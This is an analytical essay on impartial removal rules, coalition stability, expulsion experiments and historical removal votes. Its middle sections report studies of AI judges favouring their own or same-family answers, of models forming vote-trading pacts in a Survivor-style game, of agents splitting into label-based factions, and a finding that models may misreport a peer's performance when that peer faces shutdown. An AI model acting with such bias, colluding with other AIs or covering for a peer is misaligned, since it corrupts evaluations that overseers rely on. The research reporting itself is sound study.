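A removal rule could ask developers which rivals they trust and expel one that lacks support. Such a rule is impartial if a developer's own answer can't affect whether it is removed. Alon and colleagues proved that if an impartial rule always removes exactly one developer and doesn't use randomness, it can't guarantee that the only developer anyone trusts will be spared. Suppose there are three developers, Aspen, Birch and Cedar, and the rule removes Cedar when nobody names anyone. If only Aspen names Cedar, the guarantee requires the rule to spare Cedar. The rule can't remove Aspen either, because only Aspen's answer has changed, so it must remove Birch. By the same reasoning, it must remove Aspen if only Birch names Cedar. If both name Cedar, the rule would have to remove both Aspen and Birch, since neither can escape removal by changing its own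 answer, but it can remove only one.

If Alder alone names Cedar, the rule must spare Cedar. Alder was safe before and its own vote cannot change that, so Birch must be removed. If Birch alone names Cedar, Alder must be removed for the same reason. If both name Cedar, Birch must still be removed, because only Birch's vote differs from the first case, and Alder must still be removed, because only Alder's vote differs from the second. But the rule is meant to remove one developer, so it cannot remove both. Alon and colleagues point out that the result applies to a version of *Survivor*, the television show in which contestants vote one another out.

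Audits can help where impartial voting fails. Olckers and Walsh describe a method that Bao and colleagues designed for criminal networks. An inspector picks one suspect at random, asks that suspect to name another, investigates both, and fines only the one who is more criminally active. The first suspect's best strategy is to name whoever they think is worst. A regulator could do the same with developers, getting useful information from their self-interest instead of having to suppress it. The method only works if the regulator can tell from the audits which of the two is worse.

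### What impartiality does not stop

Impartial rules are designed for participants who act alone. Elm and Fir, which have no nominations, could agree to nominate each other. Under the partition mechanism, neither vote helps the developer that casts it, but each vote helps the other developer whenever the two are on opposite sides of the partition.

Alon and colleagues showed that a rule that prevents such trades can make very little use of the nominations. Suppose a rule chooses one of six developers and ensures that no two can both gain by coordinating. If nobody nominates anyone, at least two developers have a one-in-five chance or less of being chosen. If those two nominate each other, the rule must not raise both their chances, so at least one still has one in five or less. That developer can withdraw the nomination it made without changing its own chance. It is then the only nominee,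 yet its chance is still at most one in five, compared with one in six if the developer were picked at random.

Participants may also care which of their rivals wins. Olckers and Walsh report that entrepreneurs in a field experiment in India favoured friends and family when they assessed one another for business grants. A developer with several models in a contest has a similar interest, since each model could vote for the developer's other models. The partition mechanism can deal with known ties by putting the connected participants on the same side, where their votes for one another never count. It cannot do this for alliances that the organiser doesn't know about.

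Finally, although an impartial rule removes a reason to lie, it doesn't reward participants for telling the truth. Testing five rival models takes time and money, and a developer whose answer cannot affect its own chances might as well guess. Holzman and Moulin assume that participants have an honest opinion and will report it if lying gains them nothing. This is more plausible for scientists choosing a prizewinner than for companies that want one another to fail.

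### AI models as judges

An AI model that grades other models usually has no contract to win, but it may still favour its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, on 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers, including its own, without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Because this compares rankings of the same answer, a model does not look biased just for writing good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, and giving them a list of grading criteria did not remove the bias. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

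Ignoring each model's verdict on its own answers solves only part of the problem, because models also favour other models from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *Who Judges Matters*. No model judged its own output, yet all four families gave their own members extra support, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

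Awuni and colleagues measured judges' bias toward their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen and Yi were equally biased by this measure, at 7.6 points each. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers is misleading, because it mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen looks very biased in that comparison (16 points) and Yi looks unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

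Much of this may be a preference for familiar prose. Judges found text from their own family much easier to predict, and accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61 percent. Replacing a balanced panel of judges with a different one still changed 18.5 percent of the pairwise results. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than family. In 55 percent of cases, a judge picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places.

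Models do not always favour their own family when they act as judges. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini 3.1 did so consistently when grading explanations of how parts of a neural network work. The final score was the lower of the two judges' grades, so that neither could inflate a relative's score alone. This rule would work poorly with strategic judges, however, because either one could pull down a rival's score with a low grade.

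### AI models voting one another out

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses a game modelled on *Survivor* to study how AI models behave when they compete for votes. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation, makes a pitch to the whole group, and votes in secret to eliminate someone. The player with the most votes leaves the game. After the fifth round, the two finalists make a last pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

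Players can improve their own chances by voting out a strong rival, so the elimination votes are not impartial. The final vote is impartial because the jurors have already lost and the finalists do not vote. If self-interest were the only source of bias, the jury should be fair.

It was not quite fair. In 999 games with 49 different models, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider than jurors from other providers were. Murphy looked only at finals between two different providers and adjusted for how popular each provider's finalists were in general. The effect varied by provider:

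| Provider of juror and finalist | Extra support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 |
| Google | 10.4 |
| xAI | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 |

Only OpenAI's figure is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, so the order of the other three may be due to chance. Because the names were anonymous, the jurors could judge only by what the finalists had written and done. Their preference may therefore reflect a shared style, or shared ideas about what makes a good player, more than loyalty to a company.

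An effect of this size would change some results but not most. If the other four jurors are equally likely to vote either way, the fifth decides the winner 37.5 percent of the time. One juror from the finalist's own provider then raises that finalist's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, or 6 at OpenAI's rate. The top model, GPT-5.5, won 68 of its 152 games, when it would win about 22 by chance, and jurors from its own provider probably can't explain a lead that big. Still, a provider could gain a little by entering more models, because more of the jurors would then be its own. Murphy acknowledges that the ranking method ignores this, since it assumes that a model's strength does not depend on which other models are playing.

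The players also traded votes. In a game that Murphy reproduces, two players agreed in their first private conversation not to vote against each other and to target whoever made the weakest pitch. In the third round, another player complained that two rivals were using nearly identical phrases and must be coordinating. Three of the five remaining players then voted the complainer out. The original pact lasted until the fifth round, when one partner voted against the other.

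### Do AI models form factions?

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) removed the competition by putting 9 to 25 agents from three to five families of open-weight models into games in which the whole group succeeds or fails together. In the leader-election game, at least three quarters of the agents must agree on a leader, and which leader they choose doesn't affect whether they succeed. In the exclusion game, agents remove one another by a vote of about two thirds until only a few are left. Each round, every agent votes and sends its vote and a short message to two others it chooses.

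The researchers varied only what the agents knew about one another. Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true model family, and some saw shuffled labels, so that every agent had a false family name. To detect factions, they recorded how often an agent that received a message then voted the same way as the sender. An algorithm sorted the agents into clusters that tended to follow one another, and a score from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match) measured how well the clusters matched the labels. A group counted as factional only if agents also followed peers with their own label significantly more often than they followed other peers.

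| What the agents saw | Score in leader election | Score in exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

Factions formed in all 24 experiments with labels and in none of the 12 without. When the labels were shuffled, agents sided with those that shared their false label, and their real families made little difference. The two exceptions were in small groups of unequal families, where the false labels partly coincided with the real ones. Factions also formed when the labels were just colours such as teal and maroon, so the reputation of a company or model cannot be the whole explanation.

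The factions made groups slower and less successful. Across the tasks, groups that saw true labels needed 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens (units of text a model generates) on average, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. Labels harmed removal more than selection. With 12 agents, they cut the success rate by 14 percent in leader election and by 39 percent in exclusion. In a further test, the group elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer, and groups that saw labels gave the correct answer about a tenth less often.

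Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the operator keeps a record of which model is which. This is easy to do and seems sensible for groups of agents that work together, but it will not make AI judges neutral. Murphy's jurors favoured their own provider without seeing any names, and Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the names slightly reduced self-preference, by about 0.09 positions. A judge that grades finished answers can respond to familiar prose with or without a label, whereas agents that exchange votes over many rounds may use a label as a shortcut for deciding whom to follow. Using a panel of judges from several families, and excluding each family's verdicts on its own models, would address the bias that remains when names are hidden.

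Both sets of games differ greatly from a real licensing decision. Murphy's models received no reward for winning, and Del Giudice and colleagues deliberately gave their agents nothing to gain from who was chosen or removed. The agents in the latter study were fairly small open-weight models in text-only games that the researchers designed, so larger commercial models might not split up in the same way. In both studies the models were following instructions to play a game, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do if a vote could really shut one of them down. That case raises some concern because *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported in 2026 that models may misreport the performance of a peer that faces shutdown.

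## Which coalitions can remove a member and then hold together?

Two developers who trade nominations, as Elm and Fir could in the last example, need to trust each other only until the organiser counts the votes. Members of a coalition that expels someone need to trust each other for longer, because they stay in the group together and some of them could win the next expulsion vote against a partner.

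The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They had dictatorships in mind, but the model fits any group whose members can expel one another. Each member has some amount of power, such as votes, money or soldiers. A coalition with more than half of the group's total power can expel everyone else. Expelled members never return, and their power no longer counts. Members cannot make binding promises to spare one another later, just as no court enforces such promises in a dictatorship. Those who remain at the end share a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so each member wants first to survive, and then for the other survivors to have as little combined power as possible.

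### Who survives

Farsighted members will join an expulsion only if they expect not to be expelled later themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues call a coalition self-enforcing if no subgroup able to expel the rest would want to do so. If γ(X) is the total power of group X, then X is self-enforcing unless it contains a smaller self-enforcing group Y with γ(Y) > γ(X)/2. Whether a group is self-enforcing depends only on the smaller groups within it, so one can start with single members, who are self-enforcing because nobody is left to expel them, and work upwards.

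Take three members with powers 3, 4 and 5, and call them Three, Four and Five.

1. In any pair, the stronger member has more than half the power and can expel the weaker. No pair is self-enforcing.
2. In the full group, a majority needs more than 6 of the 12 units of power. No single member has that much. Every pair does, but no pair would hold.
3. The full group therefore has no self-enforcing majority inside it, and nobody is expelled.

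Four and Five could expel Three. But Five would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 units, enough to expel Four, so Four refuses and Three stays.

If Ten joins with power 10, a majority needs more than 11 of the 22 units. Three, Four and Five have 12 between them and form a self-enforcing group. Every other majority includes Ten, and in any group of two or three that includes Ten, Ten alone has more than half the power. The three weaker members therefore expel Ten, which is safe because their own group holds together afterwards.

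Ten would have been better off with less power. If the newcomer had power 2, several groups of three would be self-enforcing majorities. The model predicts that the one with the least total power takes over, because each of its members then gets the largest possible share. That group is the newcomer, Three and Four, who hold 9 of the 14 units and expel Five. More power helps only if there is enough of it. A newcomer with more than 12 units could expel all the others alone. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a related pattern: dictators often give jobs that require competence to political loyalists because this improves the dictators' own chances of survival.

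Among members of nearly equal power, only certain group sizes are stable. A pair is unstable because the slightly stronger member can remove the other. Three members are stable, as above. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because each contains a trio that has more than half the power and would hold together (among six, the three strongest, by a small margin). In a group of seven, no three members have a majority, and any group of four, five or six would break up, so seven is stable. By the same reasoning, the next stable size is 15, and each stable size is twice the previous one plus one.

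If every member has exactly one vote, the stable sizes change to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A pair is stable because neither member has more than half the votes. So a committee whose members have equal votes could behave quite differently from one whose chair has slightly more influence.

A stable group also can't safely admit a single newcomer unless the newcomer's power exactly equals the old members' combined power. Otherwise, one side has more than half of the enlarged group's power and can expel the other and remain stable.

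### Two other tests of stability

Game theorists more often use the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition could improve on for all its members by acting together. Suppose Three, Four and Five share $12 million in proportion to power, so they get $3 million, $4 million and $5 million. If Three and Four expelled Five, they would get about $5.1 million and $6.9 million, so keeping all three is not in the core. This test does not account for Three refusing to expel Five because Four would then expel Three.

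If members can also bargain over the shares, the core is empty. Any two members can take the whole $12 million, so a split is safe only if every pair gets at least $12 million. Adding up the three pairs counts each member twice, so the three shares would have to total at least $18 million.

Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, is closer to the expulsion model. An outcome qualifies if no coalition could gain by jointly changing its plans, counting only changes that no subgroup of that coalition would want to abandon in turn. Cedar's victory in the licensing example at the start was an equilibrium but not a coalition-proof one, because Evaluators 1 and 2 could overturn it by exaggerating their scores together. Alder is the favourite of both, so neither would have a reason to back out. Kirneva and Núñez note that plurality voting does not always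 have a coalition-proof equilibrium, which is part of the case for their system of vetoes.

Coalition-proofness compares plans for a single decision, and people outside the coalition keep their votes. In the expulsion model, expelled members lose their votes, so a remaining member who was too weak to dominate the old group may be able to dominate the new one.

### Changing the assumptions

Most real groups differ from the model in some way, and even small differences can change who goes.

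If Three and Four could sign an enforceable contract to spare each other, it would remove the fear that kept the group together, and they would expel Five. Each prefers the other to Five as a partner because a weaker partner leaves it a larger share.

A higher threshold can have the same effect, even though it is meant to make expulsion harder. Suppose expulsion takes more than two thirds of the power. Once Three has gone, Five has only 5 of the remaining 9 units, too few to expel Four. Four and Five can therefore use their 9 units out of 12 to safely expel Three, the weakest member, which the lower threshold had protected.

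**Side payments.** Members who don't trust each other can still cooperate if one pays the other in advance. Five could pay Three $4 million to help expel Four, then expel Three and keep the remaining $8 million. Both would end up with more than they have now. But Four might anticipate this and bid for Three's vote too, and under majority rule the bidding has no obvious stopping point.

Requiring everyone's agreement can make a group's decision stable. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) studies members who sign enforceable contracts to pay one another if a given option wins. Under its consensus rule, an option wins only if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise a default applies. In one example, the default is worth a total of 13 to five members and the alternative is worth 17, but only the fifth member prefers the alternative. That member promises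 2 units to one colleague and 1 each to two others, so that nobody is worse off under the alternative, and it wins. After making these payments, the fifth member gets 7, compared with 3 under the default.

Kavner proved that under consensus such a stable arrangement always exists, and that it always selects an option with the highest total value to the members. No coalition can then gain by changing its votes and payments, which links the result to the core. For other voting rules, Kavner shows only what a coalition would need in order to upset the result. If the default is that all three members stay, consensus protects Three, Four and Five, because the prize is $12 million however few people share it, so an expulsion creates no extra money to buy the victim's consent. Consensus would also protect a member who deserved to be expelled.

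Suppose the group has $12 million to share every year, holds one vote a year, and can only suspend a member until the next vote. Four can join Five in suspending Three without fearing that Five will turn on Four next, because Three will be back before Five has the chance. For that reason, suspensions would probably be more common than permanent expulsions. They also leave the group with a returning member who may hold a grudge. In experiments on readmission, Solda and Villeval found that later cooperation and forgiveness depended on how long the exclusion had lasted and on why people thought the others had punished.

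**Uncertain power.** Four protects Three only because Four is sure to lose to Five. If Four and Five each thought they had an even chance of winning, a fight over the whole prize would be worth $6 million to each on average. That is more than either gets now, so they would expel Three and fight each other for the prize.

The model also assumes everyone thinks several steps ahead, but people often don't. When students played a version of this game for money, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, many weak players at first accepted an alliance with a stronger player, who then expelled them. The weak players became more careful with practice.

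### Expulsion in the laboratory

Economists have mostly studied expulsion in a different setting, the public-goods game, in which members choose how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, every student received 10 experimental dollars and divided them between a private account and a group account. Each dollar in the group account paid 20 cents to every member, so the group received $3.20 in total but the contributor got back only 20 cents.

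In the version with expulsion, members saw one another's contributions after each period except the last, and could then vote to remove anyone. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group with half the income and no voting. Each member who voted for a successful expulsion paid a fee of about one cent in real money.

Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67 percent of income in the first period to 8 percent in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, they began at 83 percent and reached 98 percent by period 12. Other students played the expulsion version twice. The second time, everyone still in the original group contributed all their income in periods 10 to 13. Average earnings also rose, even counting expelled members.

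Every person the groups expelled was either the lowest contributor or the second lowest, expelled at the same time as the lowest. Groups expelled 4.5 people on average when they had first played a round without expulsion. When students played with expulsion twice, the average was 2.25 the first time and 1.25 the second. Members who received some votes but were not expelled usually contributed more afterwards. Surprisingly, the more people contributed, the fewer votes they tended to cast against low contributors.

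These votes are hard to explain by self-interest alone. Only one period remains after the last vote, and selfish players would contribute nothing in it anyway, so they have no reason to pay to expel anyone. If everyone knows this, the threat of expulsion is not credible in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues concluded that at least some people care about more than their own earnings, probably because free riders annoy them.

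Expelling someone cost the other members little in a group of 16. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) raised that cost by putting 96 students in Bonn into groups of six. Each token contributed to the fund paid 0.6 tokens to every remaining member, so losing someone who gave all 10 tokens cost each of the others 6 tokens a period. Expelling a member took three votes in a group of five or six, two in a group of three or four, and one in a pair. Expelled students had to leave the group for the rest of the game. They still received their income of 10 tokens a period, but nothing from the fund.

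The groups expelled nine people in the first period, seven in the second, and 33 of the 96 over all ten periods. People who gave less than the others' average were more likely to be expelled. Contributions rose above 80 percent among those who remained, and stayed at about 70 percent when expelled members are counted as giving nothing. The published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), reports that contributions were significantly higher with expulsion except in the first and last periods, and that the net effect on earnings was positive.

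In both experiments, cooperation weakened as the threat of expulsion ran out. Among the Brown students, it collapsed in the final period, when no vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the constant threat had kept members from learning to trust one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a follow-up in which players could expel others only after the fifth of 15 rounds. Announcing that a further vote, on punishment, would follow round 10 raised contributions before that vote, which also suggests that people respond to threats they still face.

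The students expelled the weakest contributors, whereas Three, Four and Five expelled the strongest member. These results are consistent because the incentives differ. In the model, the prize is fixed, so every departure leaves more for the others. In a public-goods game, the remaining members lose the departing contributor's future contributions and gain nothing directly from sharing with fewer people. Whether a group removes its weakest contributor or its strongest member may therefore depend on what happens to that member's share.

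### A council of AI developers

In an invented example, five AI developers form a council that shares a $25 million government contract for safety research. Each developer's votes and payments depend on how much computing power it has, and developers with a majority of the votes can permanently exclude a member for unsafe conduct.

| Developer | Votes | Income if all stay | Income after the exclusions |
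|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | $8.0 million | excluded |
| Birch | 6 | $6.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Cedar | 5 | $5.0 million | $9.6 million |
| Dogwood | 4 | $4.0 million | excluded |
| Elm | 2 | $2.0 million | $3.8 million |

A majority needs at least 13 of the 25 votes. Birch, Cedar and Elm have exactly 13. Their coalition is self-enforcing because none of them has a majority within it, and if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. Birch and Cedar could choose Dogwood as their third partner, but Elm has fewer votes, so they would give up less by including it. The model therefore predicts that the council will exclude its largest and second-smallest members. The calculation doesn't depend on how safe anyone's models are, so both exclusions could be false removals.

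The council could also make the opposite mistake and keep an unsafe developer. Suppose Elm turns out to have falsified its safety tests. If Birch and Cedar exclude Elm, Birch will have 6 of the remaining 11 votes, enough to exclude Cedar. Cedar therefore has a strong reason to excuse Elm's conduct, and Birch cannot remove Elm without Cedar's vote.

If an excluded developer's share of the contract went back to the government, the remaining members would not gain that money by excluding it. Their incentives would then be closer to those of the students, who mostly punished bad behaviour. But the students could see exactly how much everyone had contributed, while the council would have to judge its members' safety from incomplete tests and from what rivals chose to disclose. The remaining members might also gain the excluded developer's customers, which the council's payment rules could not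 prevent.

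## How have real removal votes stood up to organised groups?

In the invented council, an excluded developer leaves and its votes stop counting, but in real removals people make deals before the vote, bring in outsiders to win it, or reject the result and start again somewhere else. Ancient Athens, Venice, a cryptocurrency network and OpenAI all had clear rules about who could choose or remove whom, and organised groups challenged those rules in each case.

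### Athens: a removal vote without an accusation

In the fifth century BC, the citizens of Athens could expel one person a year by ostracism. Each winter, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism, without naming anyone. If a majority wanted one, citizens gathered in the marketplace two months later and handed in pieces of broken pottery, each with a name scratched on it. The person named most often had ten days to leave Athens and faced death if he came back within ten years. He kept his property and status, but he was not charged with anything and got no hearing.

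The result was valid only if the vote reached 6,000, but ancient writers disagree about whether that meant 6,000 sherds in total or 6,000 naming the same man. Historians generally prefer the first reading, which makes the number a quorum. A quorum is easier to manipulate. Suppose 3,500 citizens name the general Nicias and 3,000 of his supporters name a rival. With a quorum, Nicias has to leave. But if 600 of his supporters stay at home, the total is only 5,900 and nobody has to leave. If 6,000 people must name the same man, staying at home never helps Nicias, because it doesn't reduce the number of sherds against him.

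Some physical evidence of organised voting survives. Archaeologists found 190 pottery sherds in a well beside the Acropolis, all naming the politician Themistocles, in the handwriting of about 14 people. They may have come from a campaign that handed out ready-made votes, or traders may have made them to sell to citizens who could not write. Either way, each writer scratched only about 14 names on average, so supplying a bloc of voters took little work.

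The best-known manipulation happened in about 417 BC, when Nicias led the citizens who wanted peace and Alcibiades led those who wanted war. According to Plutarch's *Life of Nicias*, a third politician, Hyperbolus, stirred up the people against both, hoping to rival whichever of them remained. The two met in secret and combined their factions, and the voters expelled Hyperbolus instead. Plutarch was writing some 500 years later and wasn't sure of the details. His *Life of Alcibiades* includes a version in which Alcibiades made the deal with another politician, Phaeax.

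Hyperbolus could encourage the Athenians to hold a vote, but he couldn't control whose name they wrote. The deal was also risky for its members. Suppose 3,200 of Alcibiades's supporters would have named Nicias and 3,100 of Nicias's supporters would have named Alcibiades. If both groups name Hyperbolus, he gets 6,300 votes. But if Alcibiades's supporters secretly go back to naming Nicias, and Nicias's supporters find out in time to name Alcibiades, Nicias still leads by 3,200 to 3,100 and has to leave. The deal is therefore not coalition-proof. It may have held because a double-cross would have meant secretly giving new instructions to thousands of people, and because neither leader could be sure which faction was larger.

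Plutarch says the episode disgusted the Athenians so much that they gave up ostracism. The law stayed in force, and the assembly still considered every year whether to hold an ostracism, but it never held another. Athenians instead used a type of court case that could be brought against more than one politician a year and carried harsher penalties. The accused now got a hearing, but an individual prosecutor had to start the case.

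Syracuse, in Sicily, copied ostracism in about 454 BC after a failed coup. Its version was called petalism because citizens wrote names on olive leaves, and exile lasted five years. There was no minimum number of votes, so every round of voting expelled someone. Prominent citizens, who had the most to lose and faced the highest risk of exile, withdrew from public life. Less capable people took over, and Syracuse abolished petalism within a few years. A removal rule can therefore cause adverse selection even among people it never removes.

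### Venice: lots between the votes

In Athens, faction leaders had two months to organise voters they already knew. Venice made this kind of organising much harder when it elected its head of state, the doge. The Venetian rule was for selection, not removal, since doges served for life and Venetians forced only a few to resign, but organised groups posed the same problem.

From 1268 to 1797, Venice elected its doge in ten rounds. The Great Council, which had about 480 noblemen at the start, drew 30 of its members by lot and then nine of those 30. The nine elected a group of 40, which a lottery cut to 12. Elections and lotteries kept alternating, producing groups of 25, 9, 45 and 11. The last 11 elected 41 men, who chose the doge. Candidates for the elected groups needed about three quarters of the votes (seven out of nine, for example), and the doge needed 25 out of 41. No group could include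 two members of the same family. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) concludes that the procedure seems designed to stop a family from planting its own candidate, and notes that Venice also secluded the voters.

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, worked out how two rival factions would fare. The first nine men matter most. If seven of them belong to one reasonably large faction, that faction can control every later round. If neither side has seven, they must negotiate over the next group. A minority with 138 of the 480 electors, or 29 percent, was more likely than not to force such a negotiation. For a large electorate, their formula gives these chances of winning:

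| Share of electors in the faction | Simple majority | One ballot drawn at random | Venetian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 40 percent | 0 percent | 40 percent | 33 percent |
| 51 percent | 100 percent | 51 percent | 52 percent |
| 77 percent | 100 percent | 77 percent | 90 percent |

Someone who bribes 51 percent of the voters is certain to win under simple majority but has little better than an even chance under the Venetian rule. The drawback is that someone who bribes 40 percent has a one-in-three chance, compared with none under simple majority. The Venetian rule is therefore most useful where an attacker might capture more than half the voters at once. Mowbray and Gollmann had computer networks in mind, where one security hole can affect most of the machines. A panel of AI judges built on similar models has much the same weakness, because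 a single trick may fool most of them.

Venice repeatedly had to repair its procedure for electing the doge. At first, an appointed nobleman drew the lots and could have cheated. From 1328, a boy drew them instead, and an official chose him by taking the first boy he saw after praying in St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. In 1423, Francesco Foscari jumped from 17 votes in one ballot to 26 in the next and became doge. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, drawn others into voting for Foscari to stop that candidate, and then switched to Foscari themselves. The trick depended on voting on candidates one at a time, and Venice later moved to voting on all of them together.

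The procedure also did little to widen access to power. Of the 75 doges it produced, 70 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297. Drawing lots prevents a faction from knowing which members to bribe, but it can only select people who are already on the list. A licensing body could still draw its evaluators by lot after developers have applied. Cedar, the developer that had two of the five evaluators on its payroll, would then have had to pay many more experts to be sure of the same influence.

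### Steem: an election won in 44 minutes

Steem is a blockchain (a shared database that many computers maintain together) best known for the social network Steemit. Twenty elected "block producers", plus one from a rotating list, run the system and can change its rules if 17 of them agree. People vote for block producers by locking up, or "staking", some of their coins. Each staked coin counts in full for every candidate the voter chooses, up to 30.

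The company that launched Steem held about 20 percent of all the coins and had promised never to vote with them. In early 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, bought the company without making the same promise. On February 24, the block producers changed the software so that those coins couldn't vote, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023), used the blockchain's own records to reconstruct what followed on March 2:

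1. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked coins worth about $7.5 million. They and six other accounts then handed their voting power to a single proxy.
2. In the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had almost no other support. All 20 won seats, and every leading block producer dropped exactly 20 places.
3. In the last nine minutes, the new block producers lifted the ban on the company's coins, which then voted to keep them in office.

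Much of the voting power came from coins that three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, held for their customers. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the exchanges used the same proxy as the company's own accounts. Until then, Steem's users had widely assumed that exchanges would stay neutral.

Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes within about a day, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). This made little difference, because Sun had needed their alliance for less than an hour and could now vote with the company's coins. In a statement reproduced by ForkLog, Sun said he had only wanted to protect private property from "malicious hackers". His complaint had some basis, since the old block producers had disabled coins he had paid for, but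 they were enforcing a promise that other users had relied on.

The voting rule made the takeover cheaper. Suppose the community has 100 coins and coordinates perfectly. An attacker needs 17 of the 20 elected seats, so the community must hold four to block a takeover. If each coin can support 30 candidates, the attacker needs just over 100 coins, because the same coins count for every seat. If each coin can support only one candidate, the community puts 25 coins behind each of four candidates, and the attacker needs more than 25 behind each of 17, or over 425 in total. The attacker needs the same total if each coin can support four candidates, so a limit stricter than four adds no protection. Jeong (2020), in *Centralized Decentralization*, also found that reducing the number of votes per account makes a takeover more expensive only up to a point.

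Steem's users hadn't coordinated before March 2, and had spread many of their votes over candidates too weak to win. A respected member then posted a list of candidates to support, and within a day users made nearly 40,000 changes to their votes and proxies, about a hundred times the usual number. They regained some influence, but not enough to take back control.

On March 20 they left and launched a copy of the blockchain, called Hive, that excluded the company's coins. cryptonewz's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi were supporting the breakaway by then. The new block producers on Steem blocked the accounts of some of their opponents, and an investor quoted by cryptonewz (2020) complained of losing money as a result.

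Both chains were less evenly governed just after the split than Steem had been before the takeover. Li, Xu and colleagues measured how many of the largest voters it took to account for half of the blocks produced. The number was 49 before the takeover and fell to two on the day it happened. Just after the split, it was five on Steem and 29 on Hive, the breakaway chain.

Hive then changed its rules so that newly staked coins do not count in governance votes for 30 days, as its developers announced in *Hive Hardfork 24*. This delay would have stopped the 44-minute takeover, because the community would have seen the exchanges stake their coins a month before they could vote with them. The rule would not stop an attacker who is willing to wait, and it delays honest newcomers.

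### OpenAI: a board that could dismiss but not replace

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. The board had full legal power over him, but five days later he was back in the job, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

In between, the alternative to keeping Altman changed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The directors had first chosen between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. Now they risked being left with an almost empty company while Altman led much the same team at Microsoft, where they would have no authority over him. That outcome looked worse to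 directors who were more worried about Altman escaping oversight.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter takes little effort, and it becomes safer as more colleagues sign. Leaving would have been a bigger sacrifice, though Microsoft's offer reduced the risk. Employees who owned OpenAI shares could also expect to lose money if the company fell apart. The board had no comparable alternative. A merger might have kept the company running without Altman, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a proposal to combine the two companies that month, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

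Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, cast one of the four votes, then changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He said he backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, and did not say he had been wrong about Altman's honesty.

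Other witnesses supported parts of that account. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, testified that no single event led to the dismissal and pointed to a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

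The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, reached a more mixed conclusion in March 2024. According to the summary, which is all that OpenAI published, the old board acted within its powers and trust had broken down, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary also says the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The testimony and the review both describe a loss of trust, but they disagree about whether it was reason enough to dismiss him. Neither settles the question, because the testimony came from people who had fallen out with Altman and the review came from a firm working for the company that had just reinstated him.

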